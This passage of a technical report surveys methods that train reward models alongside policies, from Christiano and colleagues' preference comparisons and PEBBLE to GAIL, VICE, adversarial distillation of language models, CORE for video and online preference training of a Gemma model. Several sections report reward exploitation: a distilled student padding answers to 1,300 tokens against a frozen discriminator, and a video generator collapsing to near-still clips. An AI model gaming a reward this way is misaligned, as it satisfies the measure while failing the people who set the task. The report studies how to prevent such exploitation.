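Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a true reward, which they hid from the agent and used to measure performance. They blanked out the score display in the games and removed the rule that ends an episode when a robot falls over, because the ending would have given the agent information about the task. Contractors gave most of the answers, taking three to five seconds for each. For comparison, a program also answered queries by choosing the clip with the higher true reward.

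On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Training on the learned reward gave similar average results but higher variance. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also credits behaviour that usually leads to success and so gives the agent earlier guidance. The results with human labels come from one run per task, while the others are averages of five runs, so small differences between them mean little.

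The Atari results, with 5,500 human comparisons, were more mixed. The agents learned substantially on most games, but on Qbert the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer labels from the program. But on the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than one trained on the true reward with a comparable algorithm. An untrained agent almost never overtakes another car by chance, so it gets little to learn from the true reward, but the labellers also gave credit for getting closer to another car.

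The method is meant for tasks that have no reward formula. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in less than an hour. The evidence of success is video.

### Labels collected only at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested whether labels had to keep arriving during training by giving some agents the same number of comparisons, all collected at the beginning. These agents did badly. In Pong, where each player tries to knock a ball past the other's paddle, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves indefinitely. The policy met new situations as it changed, but the reward model had captured only the part of the true reward that mattered in the early ones. The early clips probably contained many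 lost points and few won ones. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to be "intertwined" with reinforcement learning rather than supplied once.

A program answered the queries in this experiment, so human error can't explain the failure. But the labelled clips came from policies that had barely trained, so their coverage was about as poor as a fixed data set's could be. The experiment shows that early labels aren't enough, but it doesn't compare joint training with training on deliberately collected data, such as the staged near-misses in the assembly experiments. A Pong data set that included expert play might have taught the agent to score.

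### PEBBLE: keeping old experience and rescoring it

Policy-gradient methods handle a changing reward by discarding their data, so the agent needs more steps to improve and a person may have to supervise for longer. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead uses soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm. It stores every step in a *replay buffer* and trains on random samples from the buffer, so each step can contribute to many updates.

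The buffer holds records of the form (observation, action, reward, next observation). Soft actor-critic trains a value network $Q$, which estimates the total future reward of taking an action in a given situation. Each record supplies a target for that estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \;\rightarrow\; r + \gamma\,V(s'),$$

where $s$ is the situation, $s'$ is the next one, $V$ is its estimated value and $\gamma$, here 0.99, discounts the future slightly. Suppose the robot arm scraped the socket's rim early in training, the reward model of the time scored the movement 0.8, and $V(s')$ is 5. The target is $0.8 + 0.99 \times 5 = 5.75$. People then label scraping as bad, and the refitted model scores the same movement 0.1. The record in the buffer still contains 0.8, so the value network keeps learning to approve of scraping. A buffer filled over many refits mixes the rewards of many different reward models.

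PEBBLE fixes this by recalculating every reward in the buffer each time the reward model changes. In the example, the target falls to 5.05. Only the reward in the record is out of date, because the simulator would still respond to that action in the same way. The reward model can produce a new score from the stored observation and action, so relabelling requires no new behaviour or human answers. It doesn't correct the value network at once, since $V(s')$ was also learned from old rewards, but further training on the new targets gradually does.

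The other addition addresses the start of training. Two clips of a robot twitching at random give a person little to choose between, and the answers teach the reward model little. PEBBLE therefore begins with 10,000 steps in which no person is involved and the agent earns a reward for novelty:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest situation to $s$ in the buffer. The agent earns more for reaching situations that are far from anything it has already stored. When the questions begin, people see varied and more coherent movements, and relabelling turns the exploratory records into training data for the real task. After that, the algorithm alternates. In the locomotion tasks it asked a batch of questions every 20,000 steps, refitted the reward model, relabelled the buffer and resumed training.

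The number of comparisons varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Comparisons | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking and running (three robots) | 400, 700 or 1,400 | Program using the true reward |
| Four simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a door | 2,500 to 10,000 | Program using the true reward |
| Two further manipulation tasks: opening a drawer, sweeping an object into a hole | 25,000 or 50,000 | Program using the true reward |
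| Swinging a pole; a backflip | 50 each | The researchers |
| Waving a leg; walking on both legs | 200 each | The researchers |

With 1,400 comparisons on the locomotion tasks, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer policy-gradient algorithm, but even with 2,100 comparisons it fell short of the same algorithm trained on the true reward. When they added PEBBLE's components one at a time on a four-legged walking task, relabelling improved performance substantially and the exploration phase improved it further.

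The backflip took 50 comparisons, while the 2017 method used 900 on the same kind of robot. This wasn't a controlled test, because in both cases the researchers themselves gave the labels and judged the outcome. In the manipulation tasks, a program answered the comparisons, which makes it easy to overlook how much human time they would take. At three to five seconds each, 50,000 comparisons would take a person 42 to 69 hours.

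Human labels can help even when a reward formula exists. In one task, the standard formula for a simulated walker gave the maximum score to an agent that moved on one leg. With 200 human comparisons, the agent walked on both legs.

### Which clips to show

There is only limited evidence that choosing clips carefully helps, even though people can compare only a tiny fraction of the behaviour. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing pairs by disagreement performed worse than choosing at random on some tasks. Lee and colleagues found that choosing by uncertainty helped on the four-legged robot and generally on the harder manipulation tasks, but made little difference on the easy ones. Ibarz and colleagues had observed something similar in 2018.

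There are several ways to measure uncertainty, and they can favour different pairs. Suppose the three reward models give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning one comparison, and all three give it 50% in another. The average is 50% both times, so a rule that looks for averages near 50% (entropy-based selection) treats the pairs as equally good questions. Disagreement favours the pair with 90%, 50% and 10%, because its answer will show that some of the models are wrong. *Information gain* makes this precise by subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual models from the uncertainty of their average:

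$$I = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i H(p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction of model $i$, $M$ is the number of models and $H(p)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome in bits. The gain is 0.35 bits for the pair on which the models disagree, and zero for the pair that all of them consider a toss-up.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared these rules on 12 control tasks, using five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and only 60 comparisons per task. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random selection with all five. This suggests that the disappointing results of 2017 were partly due to the measure used. But the experiment drew its clips from a fixed set of recordings rather than from a changing policy. And when Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the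 finished reward models, all the methods led to similar performance, even though some had predicted people's answers more accurately.

*Query-policy misalignment* is one explanation for such a gap. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that a question can teach the reward model a lot without helping the policy, because it concerns behaviour the policy abandoned long ago. The paper proposes drawing clips from recent behaviour instead of the whole replay buffer, which takes about 20 lines of code to add to an existing method. This also raises the on-policy share of the reward model's data, which limits how far errors can grow as the policy changes. However, query-policy misalignment can't explain why disagreement did harm in 2017, since those clips already came from the latest behaviour.

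Uncertain pairs may also be hard for people to judge, so *SENIOR* (2025) selects clips with clearly different movements to make the labels more reliable. This difficulty doesn't explain the 2017 result either, because a program with access to the true reward answered the queries in that experiment.

For many tasks, random selection may be good enough. *LEMUR* (2026), which trains agents for several people with conflicting preferences, compared it with picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large. The extra computation brought only a modest gain, and the amount of behaviour in each clip mattered more than which clips people saw. Christiano and colleagues also found that longer clips were more informative per comparison, but less informative per frame. They chose the shortest clips that didn't make people spend most of their time working out what was going on.

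### Recent work on robots and drones

PEBBLE remains a standard starting point. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) begins its survey of interactive preference learning with PEBBLE, and *SENIOR* relabels its replay buffer as PEBBLE does. *PRIMT* (2025) uses PEBBLE as the basis for all the methods it compares, with an ensemble of three reward models and relabelling after each update. However, it takes its feedback from foundation models (large general-purpose networks) and allows up to 20,000 labels per run, which few experiments could collect from a person.

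Most of this research takes place in simulation with a program as the labeller. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, went further and taught a drone to fly continuous vertical loops. Their method keeps the policy-gradient approach of 2017 and adds PEBBLE's exploration phase. It also makes more use of the ensemble, which here has five reward models. If $\mu$ is the average score of a clip and $s$ expresses how far the models' scores for it spread, the predicted preference is

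$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of one point means a 98% preference if the square root is 0.5, but only 69% if it is 2. The policy earns a bonus in situations where the models disagree, which leads it to produce clips that are worth labelling. Before each refit, the algorithm tests every model on the newest labels and resets the worst one to random parameters.

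With 1,000 comparisons made by a program, this method reached 88.4% of the performance of training on a hand-written reward, while the standard policy-gradient version reached 55.2%. The average score rose from 239 to 281 with the new preference formula, fell to 154 with the disagreement bonus and rose to 382 with the resets. Each figure averages three runs with standard deviations between 81 and 187, so a repeat could easily change the order, and it is hard to tell which change was responsible for the improvement.

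Merk and colleagues then replaced the program with a person, who made 1,000 usable comparisons. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The resulting policy flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training, as did the policies trained in the other ways. The person also taught the drone a vertical figure of eight, for which nobody had written a reward.

This person had designed the hand-written reward but agreed with it in only 60.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to qualities such as smoothness and timing, which are hard to express in a formula. Some of it may also be inconsistency, as they report no test of how often the person would give the same answer twice. Either way, the low agreement is a reason for caution about experiments in which a program labels the clips, because they test how well an agent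 can recover a known formula from comparisons, which may be quite different from learning what a person wants.

Other work tries to ask people fewer questions. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from what engineers already know about the task and uses human comparisons to learn only a correction. *OHP-RL* (2026), which trains real robot arms, treats an operator's interventions as preferences, so a person who takes over to prevent an accident also supplies training data.

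Some researchers deliberately avoid training the reward model and the agent together. *PrefMoE* (2026) trains competing reward models on the same fixed set of human comparisons, uses each to score existing recordings, and only then trains the policies. Such an experiment is easier to control, but it can't show how accurate a reward model would be on behaviour that its own scores had encouraged.

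## Using the agent's own behaviour as the negative examples

Early in training, nearly everything the robot arm does with the plug is a failure, so a person labelling its attempts spends most of the time marking obvious failures. Engineers can train a discriminator without these labels. They supply examples of the task done well, and the training program uses the policy's current behaviour as the negative examples. Engineers don't have to stage failures such as a tilted plug, because if the policy starts leaving plugs tilted, those attempts appear among the negatives in the next batch and their score falls.

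The program also labels the policy's successes as negatives. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the discriminator's output depends on how often each kind of behaviour occurs in the positive and negative examples.

### What the discriminator's score measures

Let $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the share of some behaviour $x$ in the reference examples and $p_{\text{policy}}(x)$ its share in what the policy does. The discriminator outputs $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is a reference example. If it trains on equal numbers of both kinds, its expected loss on $x$ is proportional to

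$$-\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\log D(x) \;-\; p_{\text{policy}}(x)\log\big(1-D(x)\big).$$

The slope of this expression with respect to $D$ is $-p_{\text{ref}}/D + p_{\text{policy}}/(1-D)$. Setting it to zero gives the best possible output, and taking the log-odds of that output gives a reward:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{policy}}(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \log\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{policy}}(x)}.$$

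Suppose straight pushes make up 20% of the movements in the demonstrations but 5% of the policy's. For a straight push, the discriminator outputs 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8, and the reward is ln 4, or 1.39. Once the policy pushes straight 20% of the time, the output is 0.5 and the reward is 0. If the policy pushes straight 40% of the time, the output falls to 0.33 and the reward to −0.69. The reward therefore measures how much rarer a behaviour is in the policy than in the demonstrations, not how good the behaviour is.

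The average of this reward over everything the policy does is minus the KL divergence of the policy's behaviour from the reference behaviour. This average is at most zero, and is zero only when the two behaviours match. But this holds only while the discriminator is up to date. A frozen discriminator would keep giving a straight push a reward of 1.39 however common straight pushes became, and the best policy would do only whatever had the highest ratio when the discriminator was frozen.

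In theory, a single exact discriminator could be enough. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$ for leaving the policy that supplied the negatives, the best new policy is proportional to $p_{\text{policy}}\,e^{r}$, which equals $p_{\text{ref}}$. But the discriminator's estimate of $p_{\text{ref}}/p_{\text{policy}}$ would have to be right for every behaviour. This runs into the coverage problem again, because behaviours that the policy has almost never shown are missing from the negatives. Updating the discriminator as the policy changes adds these behaviours to the negatives once the policy starts to produce them.

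### GAIL, AIRL and VICE

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied this idea to control. Its method, GAIL, learns from an expert's recorded pairs of situations and actions. It needs no reward and no further access to the expert. GAIL alternates between a gradient step on the discriminator and a step of trust region policy optimisation, the algorithm that Christiano and colleagues later used for their robots. The discriminator gives high outputs to the policy's behaviour and low outputs to the expert's, and the policy minimises the logarithm of that output as a cost. This report uses the opposite convention, in which the equivalent reward is $-\ln(1-D)$.

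At a perfect match, this reward is 0.69 rather than 0. The difference matters when success ends the episode. An arm that copies the expert perfectly and seats the plug in 40 steps gets a total reward of about 28. An arm that hovers near the socket for all 190 steps gets about 42, even if the discriminator rates its movements at only 0.2. The log-odds reward would give the hovering arm −1.39 per step. But when the reward is mostly negative, the policy can gain by ending the episode early.

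On the harder simulated walking and running tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. With a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert for every amount of data that Ho and Ermon tried, while supervised copying never got beyond 60% of the expert's performance. GAIL needed fewer demonstrations than supervised copying, but it took about as many steps in the simulator as training the experts on the true reward had.

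When GAIL succeeds, its discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything and contains no information about the task. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to keep a usable reward. Their method, AIRL, also takes in expert recordings, but it builds the discriminator from two parts:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a\mid s)}.$$

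The program can calculate $\pi(a\mid s)$, the policy's own probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, so the network only has to output $f$. The log-odds reward becomes $f - \log\pi$. If the expert pushes straight with probability 0.2 in some situation, $f$ settles at ln 0.2, or −1.61. While the policy's probability is 0.05, $D$ is 0.8 and the reward is 1.39, as before. When the policy's probability reaches 0.2, the reward drops to 0, but $f$ stays at −1.61 and can still be used to rank this action against the others.

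At that point $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's probability. Under AIRL's assumptions, this is also the action's *advantage*, which measures how much better the action is than the alternatives. Fu and colleagues split $f$ further so that other agents might be able to reuse part of it. AIRL imitated the expert about as well as GAIL did on four tasks with 50 demonstrations each. One variant used a discriminator that judged whole recordings instead of single actions. This variant overfitted and failed on all but the simplest task.

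Both methods need someone to demonstrate the task from start to finish. VICE, which Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, needs only examples of the desired outcome, such as images of a plug in its socket. Its discriminator has the same form as AIRL's, but $f$ converges to the log probability that an event, here completing the task, has happened. The reward therefore means the same thing as a success classifier's output, even though nobody has labelled any failures.

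### Asking the user about apparent successes

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, adapted VICE for a real robot arm that sees only camera images. They argue that a policy can exploit a fixed success classifier unless the negative examples cover the whole space of possible situations. Policies trained against a fixed classifier failed on all three of their real-world tasks. *PAKT*'s fixed classifiers, trained on staged near-misses, worked well, but a loose mug or a cloth can end up in far more wrong positions than a part already in the gripper.

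VICE solves this problem but is vulnerable to the opposite error, a *false negative*, when the policy begins to succeed, because a few dozen example images rarely represent every kind of success. If they showed every kind in the same proportions as the policy's own successes, an ideal discriminator would give each success a score of $1/(1+s)$, where $s$ is the share of the policy's images that show success, and each failure a score of 0. The score for a success would then never fall below 0.5.

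One of the tasks was to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf. Suppose 72 of the 80 example images show the book in the left-hand slot and 8 show it in the right-hand slot, while 60% of the policy's images show it correctly placed in the right-hand slot. The ideal output for these successes is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or about 0.14. A real network can do even worse by memorising the 80 examples and rejecting everything else. Singh and colleagues report that VICE usually needed about 50,000 example images to learn a task from camera images.

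They replaced most of these examples with questions. At fixed intervals, the program takes the images collected since the last question and asks the user whether the one with the highest classifier output is a success. If it is, the program adds it to the positives. Otherwise nothing changes, because VICE already uses every image from the policy as a negative. In the bookshelf example, 40 confirmed right-slot images would raise that slot's share of the positives from 10% to 40%, and the ideal output from 0.14 to 0.4.

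Singh and colleagues introduced this rule to catch false positives, since a policy that seeks high scores will find them. The rule does this in the version without VICE, where both yes and no answers become training labels. With VICE, only a yes changes the data, so the questions must help by correcting false negatives. Asking about the images the classifier was least certain of worked less well.

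Each method started with 80 images of success, and Singh and colleagues tested each trained policy ten times:

| Task | Questions | Training time | VICE with questions | Questions only | VICE only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 90 minutes | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

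The combination was also the most reliable in simulation, where Singh and colleagues ran each method five times per task. The ranking of VICE alone and questions alone is less certain, because both varied widely between simulated runs. VICE alone learned a simulated version of the mug task in all five runs but failed on the real one.

Part of the speed comes from soft actor-critic, the off-policy algorithm that PEBBLE later used. The program calculates each reward with the current classifier when it draws a record from the replay buffer, so it doesn't have to rescore the whole buffer after each classifier update. The negative examples also come from this buffer, so they include behaviour from earlier policies.

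### Another model's answers as the reference

Language models offer a large supply of reference examples, because one model can learn to imitate another's answers, which is called *distillation*. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained small "student" models to imitate a "teacher", GPT-5-Chat, whose text is available but whose probabilities are not. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, but then the student never trains on its own output. Without the teacher's probabilities, it is also impossible to calculate how likely the teacher would have been to write what the student wrote.

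Generative adversarial distillation trains a discriminator to score the student's answers. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output for the score. The student generates eight answers to each prompt, and the discriminator trains on pairs in which the teacher's answer is chosen and one of the student's is rejected. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss for human comparisons, although no human judges these pairs. A policy-gradient method then trains the student to make the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

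Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the best score under this loss is again a log ratio:

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $\tau$ is the teacher's probability of writing answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $q$ is the probability of $y$ among the negatives, and $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt. The constant has no effect, because the student compares answers only within one prompt.

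Ye and colleagues also tested a frozen discriminator. They fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data, trained a discriminator on that student's output for two passes, froze it, and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the score with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments), while the teacher's answers averaged 329 on the main test. With joint training, the student never did this during the run. The frozen discriminator had been trained on plenty of the student's early output, so better data from the starting policy would probably not have prevented the exploitation.

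Longer answers may account for some of the measured improvement. GPT-4o compared each student's answers with its own, with a score of 50 meaning equal quality. A student with 7 billion parameters scored 48.7 before training, 49.2 after supervised fine-tuning and 50.8 after adversarial training. Its answers also grew from 345 to 414 tokens, and an automatic judge may favour longer answers. Human annotators preferred the adversarially trained models more than half the time in almost all comparisons, so length is less likely to explain the whole gain.

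The student and the discriminator also have to be fairly evenly matched. Without preliminary training for the discriminator, the same student scored 49.0, no better than with supervised fine-tuning. Without preliminary training for the student, it scored 49.7. Ye and colleagues attribute this to a discriminator that can tell the two sources apart too easily at the start. A student with 3 billion parameters also scored lower with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator (47.8) than with one of its own size (48.9).

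### Keeping some of the old negatives

If all the negatives come from the latest student, the discriminator can stop detecting a mistake that the student no longer makes but could make again. Ma and colleagues therefore filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from the previous 16 or so steps. The student still trained only on newly generated answers.

In the paper's example, the teacher gives answers of kind A 80% of the time and kind B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. If the negatives come only from the current student, the ideal reward for A exceeds that for B by ln 16, or 2.77. If earlier students gave each kind half the time, mixing in their answers in equal parts makes the negatives 35% A and 65% B, and the gap shrinks to 2.01. The reward still favours A, but it depends less on any one batch. However, the negatives no longer exactly match the current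 student's behaviour, so the pool has to be kept recent.

The old negatives raised average scores across four test sets by 1.0 to 2.0 points over the original method, for both student models and all three automatic judges. These gains are small, but the original method had improved on the untrained 7-billion-parameter student by only 0.6 to 2.7 points under the same judges. The discriminator also became steadier. In one run of 748 updates with only fresh negatives, its accuracy on new comparisons fell below 50% six times, meaning it scored the student above the teacher more often than not. With old negatives, this happened once.

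In the run with fresh negatives, the discriminator's average accuracy was 89%. If the student had matched the teacher, no discriminator could have done better than 50%. So in practice, this training improves the student long before it reaches the balance point the theory describes.

### CORE: good and bad real videos

A discriminator that compares real examples with generated ones rewards realism, which isn't the same as quality. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a model that generates video from a text description. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, working on a compressed version of the video called a *latent*. The reward model scores the half-finished latents directly, which saves the computation needed to decode them into pictures. It uses a small network, the reward head, to compute the score from features in the generator's eighth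 layer, so training the generator also changes the reward head's input.

Su and colleagues first trained the reward model on an existing collection of video pairs, with the better video in each pair labelled, and then froze it. Over 1,000 generator updates, the average reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while the motion score from VBench, a standard set of tests for generated video, fell from 68 to 28 and its image quality score fell from 67.9 to 64.2. The generator had learned to produce nearly still videos, which the reward model scored highly. VBench's measure of how consistent the subject looks from frame to frame rose, but only because a still video barely changes between frames. By the end, the reward model gave generated latents an average score of 0.78 and real ones 0.54.

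This run included an extra loss, the *flow-matching anchor*, that keeps the generator training on real videos. Without the anchor, the reward reached about 0.95 within 20 updates, the videos were blurred by step 15, and they had collapsed completely by step 100. The frozen runs don't all fail in the same way. Su and colleagues also list a frozen run that still had its full motion score at step 500 but had lost eight points of image quality.

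The choice of features also affected how long a frozen reward model lasted. With features from layer 8, the reward model picked the video labelled as better in 76% of held-out pairs, and the generator made 850 updates before its motion score fell below 30. With layer 16, the figures were 72% and 290 updates. Layer 4 had the lowest accuracy, at 68%, but lasted 420 updates, longer than layer 16, so held-out accuracy is only a rough guide to how well a reward model withstands optimisation.

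Updating the reward model during training was not enough to prevent the collapse. In one run, the motion score rose to 90 at step 300, fell to 78 at step 400 and reached 19 by step 750. With a higher learning rate, the score fell from 84 to 17 between steps 350 and 450. Evaluating a running average of the generator's parameters, a common way to smooth training, only slowed the decline.

CORE changes both sides of the training. The reward head takes 5 to 10 steps for every generator step, each on newly generated latents, so that it is up to date when the generator uses it. Its loss compares three kinds of video: good real ones ($x^+$), real ones labelled as poor ($x^-$), and generated ones ($\hat{x}$). With $\ell$ for the score before it is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, the loss is

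$$-\log\sigma\big(\ell(x^+)-\ell(\hat{x})\big) \;-\; 0.5\,\log\sigma\big(\ell(x^+)-\ell(x^-)\big).$$

Ma and colleagues' formula shows what the poor real videos contribute. The two terms amount to a single comparison in which two-thirds of the negatives are generated and one-third are poor real videos, so the ideal score is

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{good}}}{\tfrac{2}{3}\,p_{\text{generated}}+\tfrac{1}{3}\,p_{\text{poor}}} + \text{constant}.$$

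The reward model still scores videos by quality even when it can no longer distinguish real videos from generated ones. If the generator matched the good videos exactly, an ordinary discriminator would give every video the same score. This reward model, leaving out the constant, would give −0.29 to a video twice as common among the poor videos as among the good ones, and 0.18 to a video half as common.

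The generator's loss has three parts:

$$\max\big(0,\;\ell(x^+)-\ell(\hat{x})\big) \;+\; \lambda_k\Big(1-e^{-\lVert z(\hat{x})-z(x^+)\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\Big) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{fm}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}},$$

where $z$ stands for the features that the reward head reads, $\sigma$ in this formula is a fixed width, and the two $\lambda$s are weights. The first part stops pushing once a generated latent scores as high as the real video for the same prompt. The *kernel anchor* in the middle pulls the generated features towards those of that video, and the last part is the flow-matching anchor.

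The collapsed runs had instead aimed for an absolute score of 0.9. The reward head gave both real and generated latents about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target, and the loss pushed it further at every step. With the relative target, the push was zero on 44% of steps. Su and colleagues compared the generator objectives from a shared starting point, with the reward head updated throughout:

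| Generator objective | Step | Motion | Image quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | – | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| Absolute target | 500 | 56.9 | 64.1 | 96.7 |
| Relative target | 500 | 69.4 | 65.9 | 95.9 |
| Relative target and kernel anchor, weight 0.05 | 600 | 81.9 | 61.2 | 91.4 |
| Relative target and kernel anchor, weight 0.03 | 600 | 84.7 | 61.5 | 91.2 |

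The relative target stopped the loss of motion, and the kernel anchor produced the increase. Su and colleagues explain that this anchor leads the generator to copy the camera and object movement of the real video for each prompt. Much of the gain therefore comes from direct imitation rather than from a better reward. The anchor also reduces image quality, which is lower than in the frozen run after 1,000 steps. The main results list somewhat better figures for CORE (86.7 for motion and 64.4 for image quality), which match neither run in the table.

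Su and colleagues did not test CORE without the poor real videos or with a different number of reward updates, so the contribution of these two measures is unknown. They say that CORE differs from the collapsed joint runs only in the generator's objective, which suggests that the two measures could not prevent collapse without the relative target and the anchors. Training the reward model at two noise levels instead of one raised the overall VBench score from 84.92 to 85.17 but took 2.3 times as long.

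The original model's overall score was 83.96, and the best competing method in the comparison reached 84.78. CORE's advantage is clearer on a newer test of whether the video follows instructions, where it scored 38.3 and the original model scored 33.8. Training took about two hours on four GPUs. CORE's results stop at step 600, but the slower of the two unanchored runs didn't reach its lowest motion score until step 750, so it is unclear how long the anchors would keep working in a longer run.

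## Updating the reward model with fresh labels while a language model trains

A discriminator needs examples of good behaviour to compare against. If a language model is meant to write better answers than anyone has collected, people have to judge its new answers instead, which takes time. Asghari and colleagues measured how much a language model improves per judgement under different training schedules.

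The experiments started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already learned from written examples how to answer requests. Training used 200,000 different prompts on subjects such as coding, maths and summarisation. The measure of success was the *win rate*, which is the probability that the label simulator would prefer the trained model's answer to the starting model's, averaged over 1,000 further prompts.

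Three of the schedules are the sequential (offline), periodic and joint (online) ones described earlier. The fourth, *information-directed exploration*, is online training with a more careful choice of which responses to label.

### One step of online training

Each online step has five parts:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The program picks two of the 16 at random and gets a label for that pair, which makes 64 labels in all.
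3. The reward model takes one training step on these labels.
4. The updated reward model scores the responses, and the policy takes a training step on two pairs per prompt: the labelled pair, and the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.
5. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts and takes a second step, again on two pairs per prompt: the highest with the lowest, and the second-highest with the second-lowest. Nobody labels these.

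There are 64 labels for 2,048 responses, and about three-quarters of the pairs that train the policy have no label. The method uses more computation so that it needs fewer labels. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. This beat offline training but fell well short of the full online method, probably in part because it could not learn from the unlabelled pairs.

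For a prompt $X$ and a pair of responses $Y$ and $Y'$, the policy's parameters $\theta$ change in the direction

$$\Big(p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y\mid X)\;-\;\beta\sum_{\ell}\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi_\ell \,\|\, \pi_{\theta,\ell}\big).$$

Here $p(Y \succ Y')$ is the reward model's probability that $Y$ wins the comparison, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y\mid X)$ is the change in parameters that makes $Y$ more likely. If $\epsilon$ is left out and $p$ is 0.8, the policy moves towards $Y$ with strength 0.3. The program uses every pair in both orders, so the policy also moves away from $Y'$ with strength 0.3. These strengths depend only on the difference between two scores, so the general level of the scores can drift without harm as the reward model changes. The strengths also can't exceed one half, however extreme the scores become.

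### The moving anchor and the small positive constant

The second term of the update is a KL penalty, summed over the positions $\ell$ in the response. Unlike the penalty in earlier sections, it doesn't tie the policy to the starting model. It ties the policy to an *anchor* $\bar\pi$, whose parameters are a running average of the policy's own:

$$\bar\theta \;\leftarrow\; \eta\,\bar\theta + (1-\eta)\,\theta.$$

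With $\eta = 0.99$, for example, the anchor mostly reflects the last hundred or so updates. A penalty towards this anchor limits how fast the policy can move, whereas a penalty towards the starting model limits how far it can move in total. Limiting only the speed suits joint training, where new labels keep arriving for whatever the policy currently writes, but it would be riskier with a frozen reward model. Asghari and colleagues used the anchor in their offline runs too, but they saved the policy every 160 updates and kept the version with the best win rate on a separate set of prompts, which gave the offline baseline some protection against overoptimisation.

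The order of the two policies in the KL divergence also matters. This order makes the penalty large when the policy gives a very low probability to a token that is likely under the anchor, which slows the loss of variety in the policy's writing. Joint training needs that variety because the reward model learns nothing from a comparison between two identical responses.

Asghari and colleagues call the small positive constant $\epsilon$ an *affirmative nudge*. Without it, the win rate rose for a while and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier version of the policy avoided the collapse, and lowering the learning rate delayed it, but both gave worse results than adding the constant. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the strengths in the example change from +0.3 and −0.3 to +0.35 and −0.25, so the policy moves towards the better response a little more than it moves away from the worse one.

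One plausible reason this helps is that making a response less likely doesn't determine what becomes more likely instead, which could be nonsense. The policy writes the responses for labelling by choosing among its five most probable tokens at each position. For responses sampled this way, $\epsilon$ on average moves probability from all the other tokens to those five, which would counteract a slow drift into unlikely text.

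### Choosing the pair by disagreement

Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, and two responses drawn at random often have the same content. Information-directed exploration looks for a pair whose label would be informative. It adds 100 small scoring networks to the reward model, which all take the same features from the 9-billion-parameter network as input. Each is the sum of two parts, one with random parameters that never change and one that trains on the labels. The random parts make the 100 scores differ before training. Training cancels these differences for the kinds of response that have labels, but they persist for other kinds. The program calculates the probability of $Y$ beating $Y'$ under each of the 100 networks and gets a label for the pair whose probability has the highest variance across the networks.

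Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." A label for the first pair could only show a preference about wording.

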